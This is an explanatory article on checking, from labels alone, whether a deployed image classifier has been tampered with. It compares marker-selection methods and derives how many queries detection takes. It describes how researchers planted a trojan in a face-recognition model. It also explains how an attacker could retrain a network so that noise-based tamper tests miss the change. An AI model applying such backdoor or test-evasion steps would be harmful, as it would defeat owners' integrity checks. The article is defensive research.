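# Detecting tampering with a deployed neural network from its answers alone

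## What is being tested, by whom, and with what access

Tampering detection for deployed neural networks means checking whether the model answering queries is still the one its owner approved. The first experiments date from 2018 and 2019, and most of the literature concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one class from a fixed list. An owner trains a classifier, then hands it to a cloud company to run or ships it inside a device. After that, the owner can often only send pictures and read the class names that come back.

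Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, downloaded a face-recognition model called VGG Face and made a second version with the same structure but different weights. The original has 38 layers and gives every photograph one of 2,622 labels, each standing for a person in its dataset, according to PurduePAML, the researchers' supplementary website. The second version still recognises the actors A.J. Buckley and Abigail Breslin. But when a small semi-transparent stamp is added to a photograph of Breslin, or of Jennifer Lopez, whom the model never learned, it returns Buckley's name with high confidence. Planted behaviour that appears only when the input carries a secret pattern is called a trojan, or backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger.

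Liu and colleagues did this without the original training photographs. They picked an internal unit of the network and computed a stamp that strongly activates it. For each person on the list, they generated an image that the model classifies as that person. They then retrained the later layers on these images with and without the stamp. According to their timing table, the job took about 87 hours on a laptop.

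Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of only 2.35 percentage points on the original test data across several trojaned networks. VGG Face lost 2.6 points, from 78.0% to 75.4%. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019), an early paper on detecting such changes from labels alone, gives VGG Face's loss as 2.35 points in the main text and 2.60 in a footnote. But when the stamp covered 10% of the picture, accuracy stayed at 78.0%, and the network identified every stamped test image as the target. An owner who measured accuracy on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong with that version.

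A hash is a short code computed from a file, and for practical purposes any change to the file produces a different code. Hashing the weights in use would therefore expose the swap at once, but, as Le Merrer and Trédan point out, this requires direct access to the model. A hash sent by the provider shows the owner only that the provider has the right file, not that it uses that file to answer queries.

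### Weights, scores and labels

A trained network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the pixel values of a picture, layer by layer. An analyst can more or less work out what an ordinary program will do by reading its source code, but can't do the same for a network by reading its weights. Liu and colleagues call the meaning of the weights completely implicit, and this is why a trojan can go unnoticed among them.

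The network's calculation ends with one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A further step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the top-1 label, and many services return only that label.

Suppose a classifier takes a single number, x, and labels it blue or yellow. Its logit for blue is w·x, with the weight w set to 1, and its logit for yellow is always 1, so it labels any x above 1 blue and any x below 1 yellow. If someone lowers w to 0.9, the boundary between the labels moves from 1 to about 1.11. For an input of 3, the blue logit falls from 3 to 2.7, which is still above 1, so the label stays blue. For an input of 1.05, it falls from 1.05 to 0.945, so the label changes to yellow. The blue logit changes for every input except zero, but someone who sees only the labels can detect the change only with inputs between 1 and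 about 1.11.

Le Merrer and Trédan show the same effect in two dimensions. They fit a network with three hidden layers to blue and yellow dots on a plane, colour the plane according to the label the network gives each point, and then shift the weights of the first layer by 0.1. The border between the colours, called the decision boundary, bends slightly, and a few dots end up in a region of the wrong colour. They define an input x as lying on this boundary if at least two classes, cᵢ and cⱼ, share the highest probability: P(cᵢ|x) = P(cⱼ|x) = max P(c|x). The same definition applies with thousands of pixels and thousands of classes, although nobody can draw the boundary then.

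Test inputs therefore differ greatly in value. An ordinary input, meaning an unmodified picture of the kind real users send, usually lies far from the boundary of its class, so small changes to the weights don't change its label. Liu and colleagues found that borderline cases accounted for most of the accuracy their trojaned models had lost, so testers look for such cases. A marker, also called a fingerprint or sensitive sample, is a test input chosen because its label is likely to change if the model does.

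### Six ways to change a model

Two common modifications, quantization and compression, save money. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from the usual 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter and rounds every weight to one of at most 256 levels. Compression here means setting small weights to zero so that the model takes up less storage. Le Merrer and Trédan call this flooring; the more common word is pruning, which can also mean removing whole neurons. Engineers routinely do both before release, but a provider who does either after the owner has approved the model is serving a cheaper model than the approved one under the same name.

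Fine-tuning means training a model further, from its existing weights, on a small batch of new data. This adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on that batch. The motive may be harmless, such as adapting a model to a new camera, or hostile. Liu and colleagues planted their trojan by retraining, and thieves fine-tune stolen models to disguise them.

Watermarking hides a proof of origin in the model. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. One writes the mark into the weights, so reading it requires access to them. The other trains the model to give agreed labels to a few unusual pictures, so anyone who knows the pictures can check for the mark by querying the model. Both reduce accuracy. The paper cites a case in which 20 watermark pictures lowered the accuracy of a model for ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, by half a percent. An owner may well watermark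 a model before approving it. If someone else adds a watermark later, it could support a false claim of ownership.

Trojaning is always malicious. The attacker changes the weights so that inputs containing the trigger get the label they want, then adjusts the weights further so that the network's answers to all other inputs look normal.

A cruder method is to flip bits, changing single binary digits in the memory that holds the weights. The effect depends almost entirely on which digit changes. If a weight is 0.5 in the standard 32-bit format, flipping its last digit increases it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the leading digit of its exponent increases it to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, after which the network's output is probably useless. A faulty memory chip can also flip bits without an attacker.

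Le Merrer and Trédan count any action on the weights as an attack unless the model's creator or operator performed it. Exempting the operator suits a company that runs its own devices, but when the operator is a cloud provider, it would excuse the party with the most to gain from a cheaper model. A better definition of tampering is therefore any change to the weights that the owner did not authorise, whatever the motive. This covers both a trojan in a bank's face scanner and slight rounding of a flower classifier's weights. A test based on labels cannot use a narrower definition, because a changed label does not reveal why someone changed the weights.

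### On a device and behind a cloud interface

The original model is the classifier as its owner approved it, and the deployed model is whatever answers queries now. The provider runs the deployed model. The tester, usually the owner or an auditor acting for the owner, queries it to check for tampering.

In the device setting, the owner has shipped the model inside a product such as a camera or a car, and someone with access to that product may have overwritten it. Le Merrer and Trédan start from this case. One existing remedy is remote attestation, in which a distant machine proves what software it is running. It needs a special challenge-and-response protocol, often a cryptographic one, that both sides must agree to support, and many small devices have limited resources for any protection. But every such device still performs its normal function of taking a picture and returning a class.

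In the cloud setting, the model runs on somebody else's computers and the tester reaches it through the same interface as any customer. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes tampering that ranges from planting malicious behaviour to cutting the computing resources the model uses. A conference poster for the same work, *Boundary Intersection Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, adds a commercial motive, which is to make the model's owner less competitive by degrading the model. The tester may therefore suspect either the provider or an intruder, but uses the same test in both cases.

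In both settings, the tester knows more about the original model than about the deployed one. The tester normally has a full copy of the original, and can inspect its weights, read its logits and compute how each logit responds to each pixel, but sees only labels from the deployed model. The owner therefore selects a set of markers beforehand and stores them with the label the original gives to each. Later the tester sends the markers to the deployed model and compares its labels with the stored ones. A single difference is enough to raise the alarm. An auditor who has received only the markers and the recorded labels can also run this comparison, but cannot use the weights to design new markers. Le Merrer and Trédan also assume that the markers stay secret. A provider who knew them could keep the correct answers in a table and serve any model at all to everyone else.

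The tester is assumed to see only the deployed model's labels, not its probabilities. Probabilities would make the tester's job easier, since in the toy example above the blue score moved for nearly every input. But attackers can use them to copy a model through its interface, and Le Merrer and Trédan note that security researchers advise services to withhold them for that reason. Bai and colleagues add that deployed models often return only the top-1 label. A method that works from labels also works where the model returns more information. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) works in the same cloud setting and uses the term hard-label for tests of this type.

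### Ownership tests and trojan scans

Much of the literature on fingerprinting classifiers is about testing ownership, and its results do not transfer to detecting tampering. The owner suspects that a competitor's service runs a stolen copy of their model. Cao and colleagues send the service a set of inputs and conclude that its model is probably pirated if it gives the same labels as the owner's model for most of them. A thief is likely to have compressed or fine-tuned the copy, so the labels must survive those changes, but an independently trained model must answer differently. Cao and colleagues therefore choose inputs near the decision boundary but not on it, because labels on the boundary would not survive the thief's changes and every competent model would agree on inputs far from it.

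Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, turn this compromise into a formula. They begin with a picture that the model labels confidently and find the smallest alteration, δ, that takes it to the boundary. Then they stretch that alteration by a factor τ greater than 1, so that the picture ends up some way beyond. Suppose a thief's modifications shift each logit by at most ε. The lead of the top class over any rival can then shrink by at most 2ε, so the label is safe if the lead exceeds 2ε. Close to the boundary the lead grows roughly in proportion to the distance past it, at a rate c that depends on the model, which makes it about c(τ − 1)‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration. Requiring this to exceed 2ε gives the lower limit:

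τ > 1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖)

τ has an upper limit because, if it is too large, the independent models also stop giving the picture its original label, and the fingerprint no longer singles out the stolen copy. If no value of τ satisfies both limits, Yang and colleagues discard the picture.

A tamper test needs the lower limit to fail. Its markers should have a lead so small that even a tiny ε can overturn it, so τ should be as close to 1 as the tester can get it. Independent models do not matter here, because the tester asks only whether the deployed model equals the original. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict from the ownership side. It says that inputs at the point where the boundaries of many classes meet are highly sensitive and therefore "extremely vulnerable to model modifications". It cites two tamper tests that exploit this property, while its own ownership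 method moves away from the exact meeting point by giving one class a deliberate lead.

Measurements by Geng and colleagues show how hard the compromise is to strike. They built 120 modified copies of each protected model and 120 independent models, and measured how often a random copy scored higher than a random independent model, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for *IPGuard* was between 47% and 82%, depending on the network and the dataset, compared with 85% to 96% for their own method. However, Geng and colleagues were evaluating a competing method, and Cao and colleagues had reported a reliable separation in their own tests. A tamper test avoids this difficulty because it does not have to distinguish a modified copy from an independent model.

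Trojan scans also query a model with crafted inputs, but they look only for hidden triggers and work without an original model to compare against. A scan that finds no trojan therefore does not rule out that somebody has quantized, pruned or fine-tuned the model.

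## When a difference can be seen, and how many queries it takes

M(x) is the label that the original model gives to an input x, and M′(x) is the label that the deployed model gives. Le Merrer and Trédan call the two models distinguishable if M(x) ≠ M′(x) for at least one input x. In the blue-and-yellow example, lowering w from 1 to 0.9 makes the classifier distinguishable from the original because the label of 1.05 changes. Doubling both scores, to 2x for blue and 2 for yellow, also changes the weights, but no query can return a different label because blue still has the higher score exactly when x is above 1.

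A tester can't try every input. Even the small grey images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, which allows more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different images. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore add a weaker notion, in which two models are indistinguishable relative to a set S if M(x) = M′(x) for every x in S. The classifiers with w = 1 and w = 0.9 are indistinguishable relative to {0.5, 2, 3}, although they give different answers on 1.05.

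They also measure how far apart two models are on a set. The difference is the share of inputs in S whose label changes:

Δ(M, M′, S) = (number of x in S with M(x) ≠ M′(x)) / |S|

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. The meaning of this number depends on the choice of S. If S is a set of markers, Δ is the triggering ratio. If S is the stream of pictures that users send, Δ is how often users get a different answer from the one the owner approved. These two values can be far apart for the same pair of models.

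A loss of accuracy gives only a lower limit on how many labels changed. When accuracy falls by one percentage point, at least 1% of the test images have a new label, but the share may be much larger, because some wrong labels become right and others change from one wrong class to another. Le Merrer and Trédan trojaned a small digit classifier with published code, and its accuracy fell from 93.97% to 93.40%. About 5.2% of the test images they sent to it came back with a different label, which is nine times the loss of accuracy. A tester should therefore store the labels and compare them one by one.

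The same caution applies to one of their own examples. They set all weights below 0.003 to zero in another digit classifier, measured 98.49% accuracy before and after, and called the two models indistinguishable on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Equal accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because the accuracy would also be unchanged if one image had gone from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, even though the labels would differ.

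### From one marker to a set

The ideal marker would be a single input whose label changes under every possible tampering. Le Merrer and Trédan think it very unlikely that anyone will find one, so they settle for a set of markers. They judge the set by the number of queries it takes and by its sensitivity, which is the probability that at least one label changes if the model is not the original.

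Suppose a given tampering changes the labels of a share p of all available markers. A marker drawn at random then misses the tampering with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, s markers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ˢ, so the probability c that at least one of them reveals it is

c = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ

To find the number of markers needed for a chosen c, require (1 − p)ˢ ≤ 1 − c and take logarithms. Dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

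s ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For 99% detection with p = 0.5, the right-hand side is 6.64, so the tester needs 7 markers. With p = 0.01, it is 458.2, so the tester needs 459. Le Merrer and Trédan print 6 and 458, which fall just short at 98.4% and 98.998%. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so 99% detection takes roughly 4.6/p queries, and halving the triggering ratio doubles that number.

The trojan changed the digit classifier's label for 5.2% of ordinary test images and 45.6% of markers made of random pixels. By the formula, detecting it therefore takes 86 ordinary images or 8 random-pixel markers. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest using 10 of these markers, which would detect the trojan 99.8% of the time, compared with about 42% for 10 ordinary images.

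Ordinary images can sometimes expose tampering, though. One trojaned version of the VGG Face model lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, so at least 2.6% of the test photographs must have changed their label. At that rate, 175 photographs drawn at random from the same test data would expose the swap with 99% probability. This method gives no such number for the version with the larger stamp, because its accuracy stayed at 78.0%.

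When Le Merrer and Trédan raised their threshold for zeroing weights from 0.003 to 0.004, accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, so the model's label must have changed for at least two of the 10,000 test images. Yet no labels changed among 100 ordinary images or 100 markers chosen for their sensitivity. If exactly two test images had changed labels, a tester drawing images at random, with repeats, would need about 23,000 draws for a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Sending the whole test set once would take 10,000 queries and would be certain to find both.

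### Markers that miss together

The formula holds exactly for one tampered model when the tester draws markers at random, with repeats, from a fixed pool. Each draw then has the same chance p of revealing the change, whatever the other draws return. But testers usually don't draw at random, and they don't know which tampering they face. The formula underestimates the chance of detection if the markers tend to catch tamperings that the others miss, and overestimates it if they all tend to miss the same ones.

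*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) builds its set of markers one at a time, each time adding the marker that activates the most neurons (the network's internal units) not yet activated by the others. Each marker leaves many neurons inactive, meaning they output zero. The weights that carry an inactive neuron's output onwards are multiplied by zero, so a small change to them doesn't affect the answer and the marker can't reveal it.

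In one test, they used a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They reduced its weights from 32 bits to 8, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 84.1%. The table compares the detection rates they measured using only top-1 labels with those the formula predicts from the rate for a single marker.

| Markers | Measured by He and colleagues | Predicted with independent markers |
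|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 84.7% | 75.3% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 97.0% |

Two markers both missed the change about 15% of the time, while the formula predicted 25%. A comparison on traffic signs suggests that selecting the markers by neurons caused the difference. When He and colleagues used one marker, random selection from the pool did about 15 points worse than selection by neurons, which puts its detection rate near 73%. From that rate, the formula predicts that two randomly selected markers will detect a tampered model about 92.5% of the time, and He and colleagues measured 92.9%.

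*PublicCheck* (2022) reports an even bigger jump. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20% of its weights removed, one marker detected the change 57% of the time and two detected it 98% of the time. If the markers worked independently, two would detect it 82% of the time. Markers drawn at random from a large pool could not produce that difference. One possible reason for it is that some of the markers lie just inside a decision boundary and others just outside. If a set has one of each from the same stretch of boundary, almost any shift in that stretch will cross one of them. But two markers don't always do better than independence predicts. For trojaned models trained on CIFAR-100, the detection rate rose from just above 88% with one marker to 98% with two, which is slightly less than independence would give.

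The number of queries also depends on what the service returns. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by He and colleagues, a single marker detected the compressed model half the time when the model returned only its top-ranked class name, and every time when it returned the top three.

In all these tests the researchers knew which tampering they were looking for, but an owner doesn't. Suppose that half of the tamperings an owner might face change the labels of 90% of the markers, and the other half change none. The average triggering ratio is then 0.45, for which the formula gives 99.2% detection with 8 markers. But the true rate can't exceed 50%, because half of the tamperings leave every marker's label unchanged. One marker detects 45% of tamperings and two detect 49.5%, so further markers from the same pool add almost nothing.

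A less extreme case is nearly as bad. If the harder half of the tamperings changed the labels of 1% of the markers instead of none, the tester would need 390 markers to reach 99% overall. The average ratio would be 0.455, and the formula would still give 8 markers.

The same thing happens whenever the triggering ratio varies from one tampering to another. For markers drawn at random, the true detection rate is

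1 − E[(1 − p)ˢ]

where E stands for the average over all tamperings, weighted by how likely each is. For two or more markers, (1 − p)ˢ is a convex function of p, meaning that its graph curves upwards. The average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the average, a result known as Jensen's inequality. The true chance of missing a tampering is therefore at least as large as the one computed from the average ratio. The two agree only when s = 1 or when every tampering has the same ratio. Averaging over tamperings makes the formula optimistic.

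Le Merrer and Trédan's derivation is correct here because their p applies to one given tampering. But they define sensitivity as the chance of detecting any tampering, and a ratio measured on one attack isn't enough to determine that chance.

Real tamperings differ in this way. In 2024, Bai and colleagues tested six types on image classifiers, including trojans, pruning and flipped bits. They made ten tampered models of each type, generated 1,000 markers for each method, and drew a random subset of markers 100 times for every tampered model. Their detection rate for a type is the share of these 1,000 trials in which at least one label changed. With one marker per trial, this is the average triggering ratio. On CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, two older methods of choosing markers did much worse against the two types that made only small changes aimed at individual pictures than against the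 other four. A single average over all six types would have hidden this difference. Even the rate for one type is an average over ten models, though a much narrower one.

An owner who wants a guarantee should therefore use the lowest triggering ratio among the tamperings of concern in the formula, not the average. That ratio may be so low that the test needs hundreds of queries.

Averages can also mislead a tester who is choosing the markers. Bai and colleagues define the expected sensitivity of an input x as

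S(x) = E[D(f(W, x) ‖ f(W + ΔW, x))]

where f(W, x) is the list of probabilities the model computes for x with weights W, ΔW is a change to those weights drawn from a distribution of tamperings, and D measures how much the two lists of probabilities differ. This scores each input separately, and a set of inputs with high scores isn't necessarily a good set. Imagine that 60% of tamperings move one part of the decision boundary and the remaining 40% move another. Markers near the part that moves more often each detect 60% of tamperings, and markers near the other part each detect 40%. A tester who picks the ten best markers one by one will place all ten near the same part and detect 60%. Two markers, one near each part, would detect everything.

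A tester checking for tampering can plan the whole sequence of markers in advance, including markers for tamperings that the earlier ones would miss. A changed label ends the test, so the tester sends another query only if every answer so far has matched the label on file. Choosing each query according to the earlier answers is more useful for working out which of many models is answering. *FBI* (2022), which uses unmodified pictures to recognise models, reports that fewer than ten queries can be enough when the tester knows all the candidate models and an algorithm picks each picture this way. When the tester doesn't know them all, *FBI* needs hundreds of queries.

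### What a changed label proves, and what matching labels prove

One changed label proves that the deployed model differs from the original, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Le Merrer and Trédan make that assumption and conclude that false alarms can't occur, since the owner recorded the correct labels before handing the model over. He et al. make the same argument. The assumption fails for services whose answers vary without tampering. He et al. add that the owner has to generate new markers after each legitimate update, since the test would flag the update too.

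If all the labels match, the conclusion depends on where the inputs came from. Suppose the tester drew s pictures at random from those users send, and let d be the share of users' pictures on which the two models disagree. The chance that all s labels match is (1 − d)ˢ. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, this chance is below 5% whenever d is larger than about 3/s. So after s matching labels, the tester can say with 95% confidence that users get a different label on at most about 3/s of their pictures. This limit is about 1% with 300 pictures and about 0.1% with 3,000.

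The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If the models disagreed more often than 3/s, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would find a changed label. The tester doesn't need a list of possible tamperings or a measured triggering ratio, because drawing the queries at random provides the independence the formula requires. The result also holds when some tamperings are easier to detect than others, because it concerns only the model that is actually running.

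The test pictures have to represent what users send. Agreement on a clean test collection is weak evidence about a service that mostly receives blurred photographs from phones. And 3/s limits only the overall rate of disagreement, so the harm may be concentrated in a few inputs. He et al. reproduced an attack on a traffic-sign classifier that made it misread 98.6% of stop signs and was meant to leave its answers on other signs unchanged. Suppose stop signs make up 0.5% of the pictures and no other label changes. Then 300 random pictures would show no difference about 23% of the time, and overall disagreement would indeed be below 1%, even though the classifier misread nearly every stop sign. An owner who worries about stop signs should draw a separate sample of 300 stop signs and apply the same limit to those. Neither sample would detect a trojan that responds only to a secret trigger.

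Matching labels on crafted markers set no such limit, because the markers don't represent users' inputs. In the example with numbers, suppose the tester's markers all lie between 1 and 1.05, and someone alters the classifier so that it also labels everything above 10 yellow. All the markers would keep their labels, even if there were three hundred of them, but if most users send numbers above 10, most users would get a wrong answer. A high triggering ratio also doesn't mean that users are badly affected. In the trojaned digit classifier, nearly half of the random-pixel markers changed their labels, but only about one in twenty ordinary images did.

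Crafted markers can still rule out particular tamperings. The owner can make an 8-bit version of the original and count how many markers change label. If half of them do, the 8-bit version would match the original on 7 randomly drawn markers less than 1% of the time, so 7 matching labels are good evidence that the provider isn't running it. Those matches can't be used to rule out a fine-tuned version for which nobody has measured the fraction of markers that change.

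How much a clean result should reassure the owner depends heavily on the true detection rate. Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the provider has changed the model. If the test detects 99% of tamperings, matching labels lower that chance to about 0.1%. If the mix of tamperings is such that the same test detects only half of them, the chance is still about 5%.

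## The first comparison of ways to choose markers

In March 2019, Le Merrer and Trédan published a comparison of four ways of choosing test inputs, using small classifiers of handwritten digits. Seven months earlier, He and colleagues had already crafted inputs to detect tampering by altering common images so that the model's output depended as strongly as possible on its weights. But two of the four methods in the 2019 comparison need no access to the weights, so the comparison can show how much that access helps.

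### Four ways to choose

In the baseline, SM, the tester draws ordinary images at random from the test set. This requires only the images and the original model's answers to them. It works if some of the images happen to lie near a decision boundary, as a badly written 4 that could pass for a 9 might. But most digits in MNIST are legible, and a trained classifier scores one class well above the others for them.

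GRID uses random noise as markers instead of pictures of digits. The tester sets each of the 784 pixels to black or white at random and records the digit that the original model returns. The tester needs to know only the size of the picture and to query the original once per marker. Noise might reveal tampering because training penalises the network only for errors on pictures of digits, so it never fixes the labels for noise. Retraining applies the same penalty, which keeps the answers on digits stable but lets the answers on noise change.

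Two noise images can differ in half their pixels and still affect the network in much the same way. A neuron in the first layer adds up its weights w for all the white pixels. For random noise with half the pixels white, that sum averages ½Σw and varies from one image to the next by about ½√(Σw²). Suppose a neuron's 784 weights average −0.01 with a spread of 0.05. The sum then averages −3.9 and varies by only about 0.7, so it is clearly negative for practically every noise image. If the neuron outputs zero for negative sums, as most modern ones do, it is off for practically all of these images. The network's answers to a whole batch of noise images may therefore change a lot after one modification and hardly at all after another.

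Squares of black-and-white noise are also conspicuous. He and colleagues kept their crafted inputs close to common ones so that an adversary would have trouble spotting them.

WGHT simulates the tampering. The tester copies the original model, changes every weight in the copy slightly, and runs the test images through both versions. The images whose labels differ become markers. This requires the weights and a collection of images, but no further mathematics, and the markers are real, unaltered pictures of digits. But the supply of markers is limited. If the weight changes alter the labels of 1% of the 10,000 test images, the tester gets 100 markers. Larger changes would produce more, but would also include images further from the boundary.

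It also matters whether the rehearsal raises or lowers the weight. In the blue-and-yellow classifier with its boundary at 1, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.98 moves the boundary to about 1.02, so WGHT would pick inputs between 1 and 1.02. These also change label when somebody lowers the weight to 0.9. If the rehearsal had raised the weight to 1.02, WGHT would have picked inputs between 0.98 and 1, which stay yellow when the weight drops to 0.9. In a large network, random changes to all the weights push the boundary outwards in some places and inwards in others, so the set should contain markers for shifts in both directions.

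BADV constructs its borderline cases. It starts from a test image and uses an adversarial attack, a technique for finding a small alteration of a picture that makes a classifier mislabel it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the network's error on the image x with label y. The gradient ∇ₓL is the list of numbers measuring how that error responds to each pixel, and computing it requires the network's weights. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every pixel becomes lighter or darker by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the error. BADV uses the smallest ε that changes the label, and the tester records the new, wrong label as the expected answer.

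The marker is sensitive because the tester stops as soon as the label changes. Suppose the network labels a picture as a 7, with a raw score 5 points above the score for 9, the next highest. Suppose also that this lead shrinks by 50 points per unit of ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The label then changes near ε = 0.1. If the tester raises ε in steps of 0.01, each step reduces the lead by half a point, so 9 leads by at most half a point in the finished marker. Tampering that shifts the two scores by 0.3 each in opposite directions could reverse that lead, but not the 5-point lead in the original picture.

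### The networks and the modifications

Le Merrer and Trédan used three kinds of network. The first, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), connects every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next. The second, a convolutional network (CNN), slides small filters across the image, so it uses each filter weight at many positions. The third, an IRNN, is a recurrent network, which reads its input piece by piece and updates an internal state as it goes. The "I" stands for the identity matrix. The weights linking one state to the next start as this matrix, so before training the network carries its state forward unchanged. The original IRNN reads an image of a digit one pixel at a time.

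They applied four modifications to these networks: quantization, flooring (setting small weights to zero), fine-tuning and watermarking. For each method, they used 100 markers and repeated the measurement ten times. They tested trojaning separately, on another network.

The watermark came from earlier work by the same researchers and a colleague, *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017). It was designed to let an owner read the mark by querying a service, without access to the weights. The researchers computed adversarial images near the boundary, some that fooled the model and some that narrowly failed to, and retrained the model to label them all correctly. The owner can later send these images to the service and check whether it labels them correctly far more often than an unmarked model would.

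For fine-tuning, Le Merrer and Trédan retrained on 300 images from the test set, which also supplies the images for SM, WGHT and BADV. A real provider probably wouldn't have the owner's test images. If the researchers drew the two groups independently, about 3 in every 100 markers would come from images used in the retraining. That overlap is too small to account for a high triggering ratio, but large enough to affect a ratio of one or two percent.

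### What changed, and on which network

Fewer than 2% of the ordinary test images changed label under any of the four modifications. Chosen markers changed label far more often, though the difference depended on the method, the network and the modification. The table gives the clearest results and the number of markers needed at each ratio for a 99% chance of detection.

| Network | Modification | Markers | Triggering ratio | Markers needed |
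|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRNN | Watermarking | BADV | 0.86 | 3 |
| IRNN | Flooring | BADV | 0.791 | 3 |
| MLP | Fine-tuning | WGHT | about 0.5 | 7 |
| MLP | Flooring | WGHT | 0.385 | 10 |
| All three | All four | Test images (SM) | under 0.02 | at least 228 |

No method came first on all three networks. One reason may be the direction in which each modification moves the boundary between classes. If a modification is equally likely to move the boundary either way, a marker so close to it that its lead is practically zero changes label half the time. A larger lead makes a change less likely. For example, if the shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, a marker whose lead is 0.3 of their standard deviation changes label about 38% of the time. WGHT's two results on the MLP are what one would expect if the markers are good and the boundary is equally likely to move either way.

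BADV's markers all lie just past the decision boundary, on the side where the model gives the wrong answer. If the wrong class's region expands, a marker ends up deeper inside it and keeps its label. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) therefore recommends placing markers on both sides, because nobody can predict which way the boundary will move. By that reasoning, at most about half of BADV's markers should flip, yet 79% and 86% of them flipped on the IRNN. So the wrong classes' regions must have shrunk around most of these markers, or other classes' regions must have expanded to cover them.

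The watermarking result follows from how the watermark is inserted. Le Merrer and colleagues retrain the model until adversarial images near the boundary get their correct labels. BADV's markers are also adversarial images near the boundary, recorded with wrong labels. The retraining pushes the boundary outwards in the kind of place where BADV puts its markers, and in the direction that changes their labels. The figure of 0.86 is therefore good evidence that BADV detects this watermark, but much weaker evidence that it would detect one that teaches the model agreed labels for a few unusual pictures.

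Flooring has no such built-in direction, but a selection effect could produce one. BADV alters each picture in the direction that changes the original model's answer with the smallest step. That direction depends on the model's exact weights. Once they change, it is only one of many fairly good directions, and reaching the wrong class takes a slightly longer step on average. A marker that had barely crossed the boundary would then return to its correct label. This would happen under any modification unrelated to the attack, though the experiment doesn't test the explanation directly.

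The recurrent design may have added to the effect. An IRNN applies the same weights at every step, so errors can build up. If the state carries over with a factor of 1.001 instead of 1, then after 784 pixels it has grown by a factor of 1.001⁷⁸⁴, or about 2.2. This network may also be sensitive to flooring because its recurrent weights start as an identity matrix, where every weight linking two different units is zero. Training has to build up those weights, and flooring removes the ones that are still small. But the network's answer changed for fewer than 2% of ordinary images, so the top digit's score must usually have been far enough ahead to stay highest despite the damage.

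A marker near the boundary can also fail for reasons unrelated to direction. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* points out that inputs found by an adversarial attack may lie at the boundary and still barely respond to a modification, because the attack takes no deliberate steps to activate the network's neurons. BADV has this gap because it brings the lead close to zero but doesn't account for how much the scores would move if the weights changed. If they move very little, the label can stay the same even though the lead is small. WGHT checks the movement directly, for one particular change to the weights, but it can only use images already in the test set, wherever they lie relative to the boundary.

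The knowledge a method requires is therefore a poor predictor of how well it performs. WGHT and BADV both need the full weights, but each did well on a different network.

### The trojan and the noise

For trojaning, Le Merrer and Trédan compared only GRID markers, which are squares of random pixels, with ordinary test images of digits. The GRID markers changed label about 45% of the time and the digits 5%, although GRID needs less information about the model than any other crafted marker in the study.

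To hide the trojan, the retraining had to preserve the network's answers on clean digits but not on noise. The tester did not need to know or guess the trigger.

An attacker who expected this test could also train the network to keep its original answers on noise. The method for GRID is public, and only the tester's particular squares of noise are secret. The attacker could produce thousands of other squares, label them with the original model before changing it, and include them in the retraining. If the network then kept its answers on noise in general, the tester's squares would no longer reveal the tampering, even though the attacker had never seen them. The 45% was measured against an attacker who did not do this.

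This test has two other limits. The study gives no trojan figures for WGHT or BADV, so we can't tell whether noise finds trojans better than they do or only better than ordinary digits do. The trojaned network was also a weaker classifier before the attack, labelling 94% of test images correctly, compared with 98.5% for another classifier in the study. A weaker classifier usually has more images near its decision boundaries, which may partly explain why 5% of ordinary images changed label here and fewer than 2% did in the main comparison.

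### Two changes that the markers missed

Le Merrer and Trédan also lowered the flooring threshold to find the point at which detection fails. At 0.004, the network's answers to all 100 markers stayed the same, although its answers to at least two of the 10,000 test images must have changed. At 0.003, its accuracy also stayed the same.

The disturbance shrinks much faster than the threshold does. Imagine a neuron with 500 incoming weights spread evenly between −0.08 and 0.08, all multiplied by inputs of 1. A threshold of 0.004 removes 5% of them, or 25 weights, and these are also the smallest ones. Lowering the threshold reduces both the number of weights removed and the size of each. Because positive and negative weights partly cancel, the typical change in the neuron's sum, relative to its usual size, is

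q³ᐟ²

where q is the share of weights removed. For q = 0.05 that is about 1%. With a threshold of 0.04 it removes half the weights, and the sum changes by about 35%. A threshold ten times as high disturbs the neuron some thirty times as much, which is why a method that catches ordinary flooring easily can find nothing when the flooring is very light.

Markers near a boundary still have some lead, so a small enough disturbance doesn't change their labels. In the earlier example, the search in steps of 0.01 left markers with leads anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Suppose light flooring moves each lead by 0.01, up or down with equal chance. Only the 2% of markers with leads below 0.01 can change labels, and on average half of them do. With this triggering ratio of 1%, all 100 markers keep their labels about 37% of the time.

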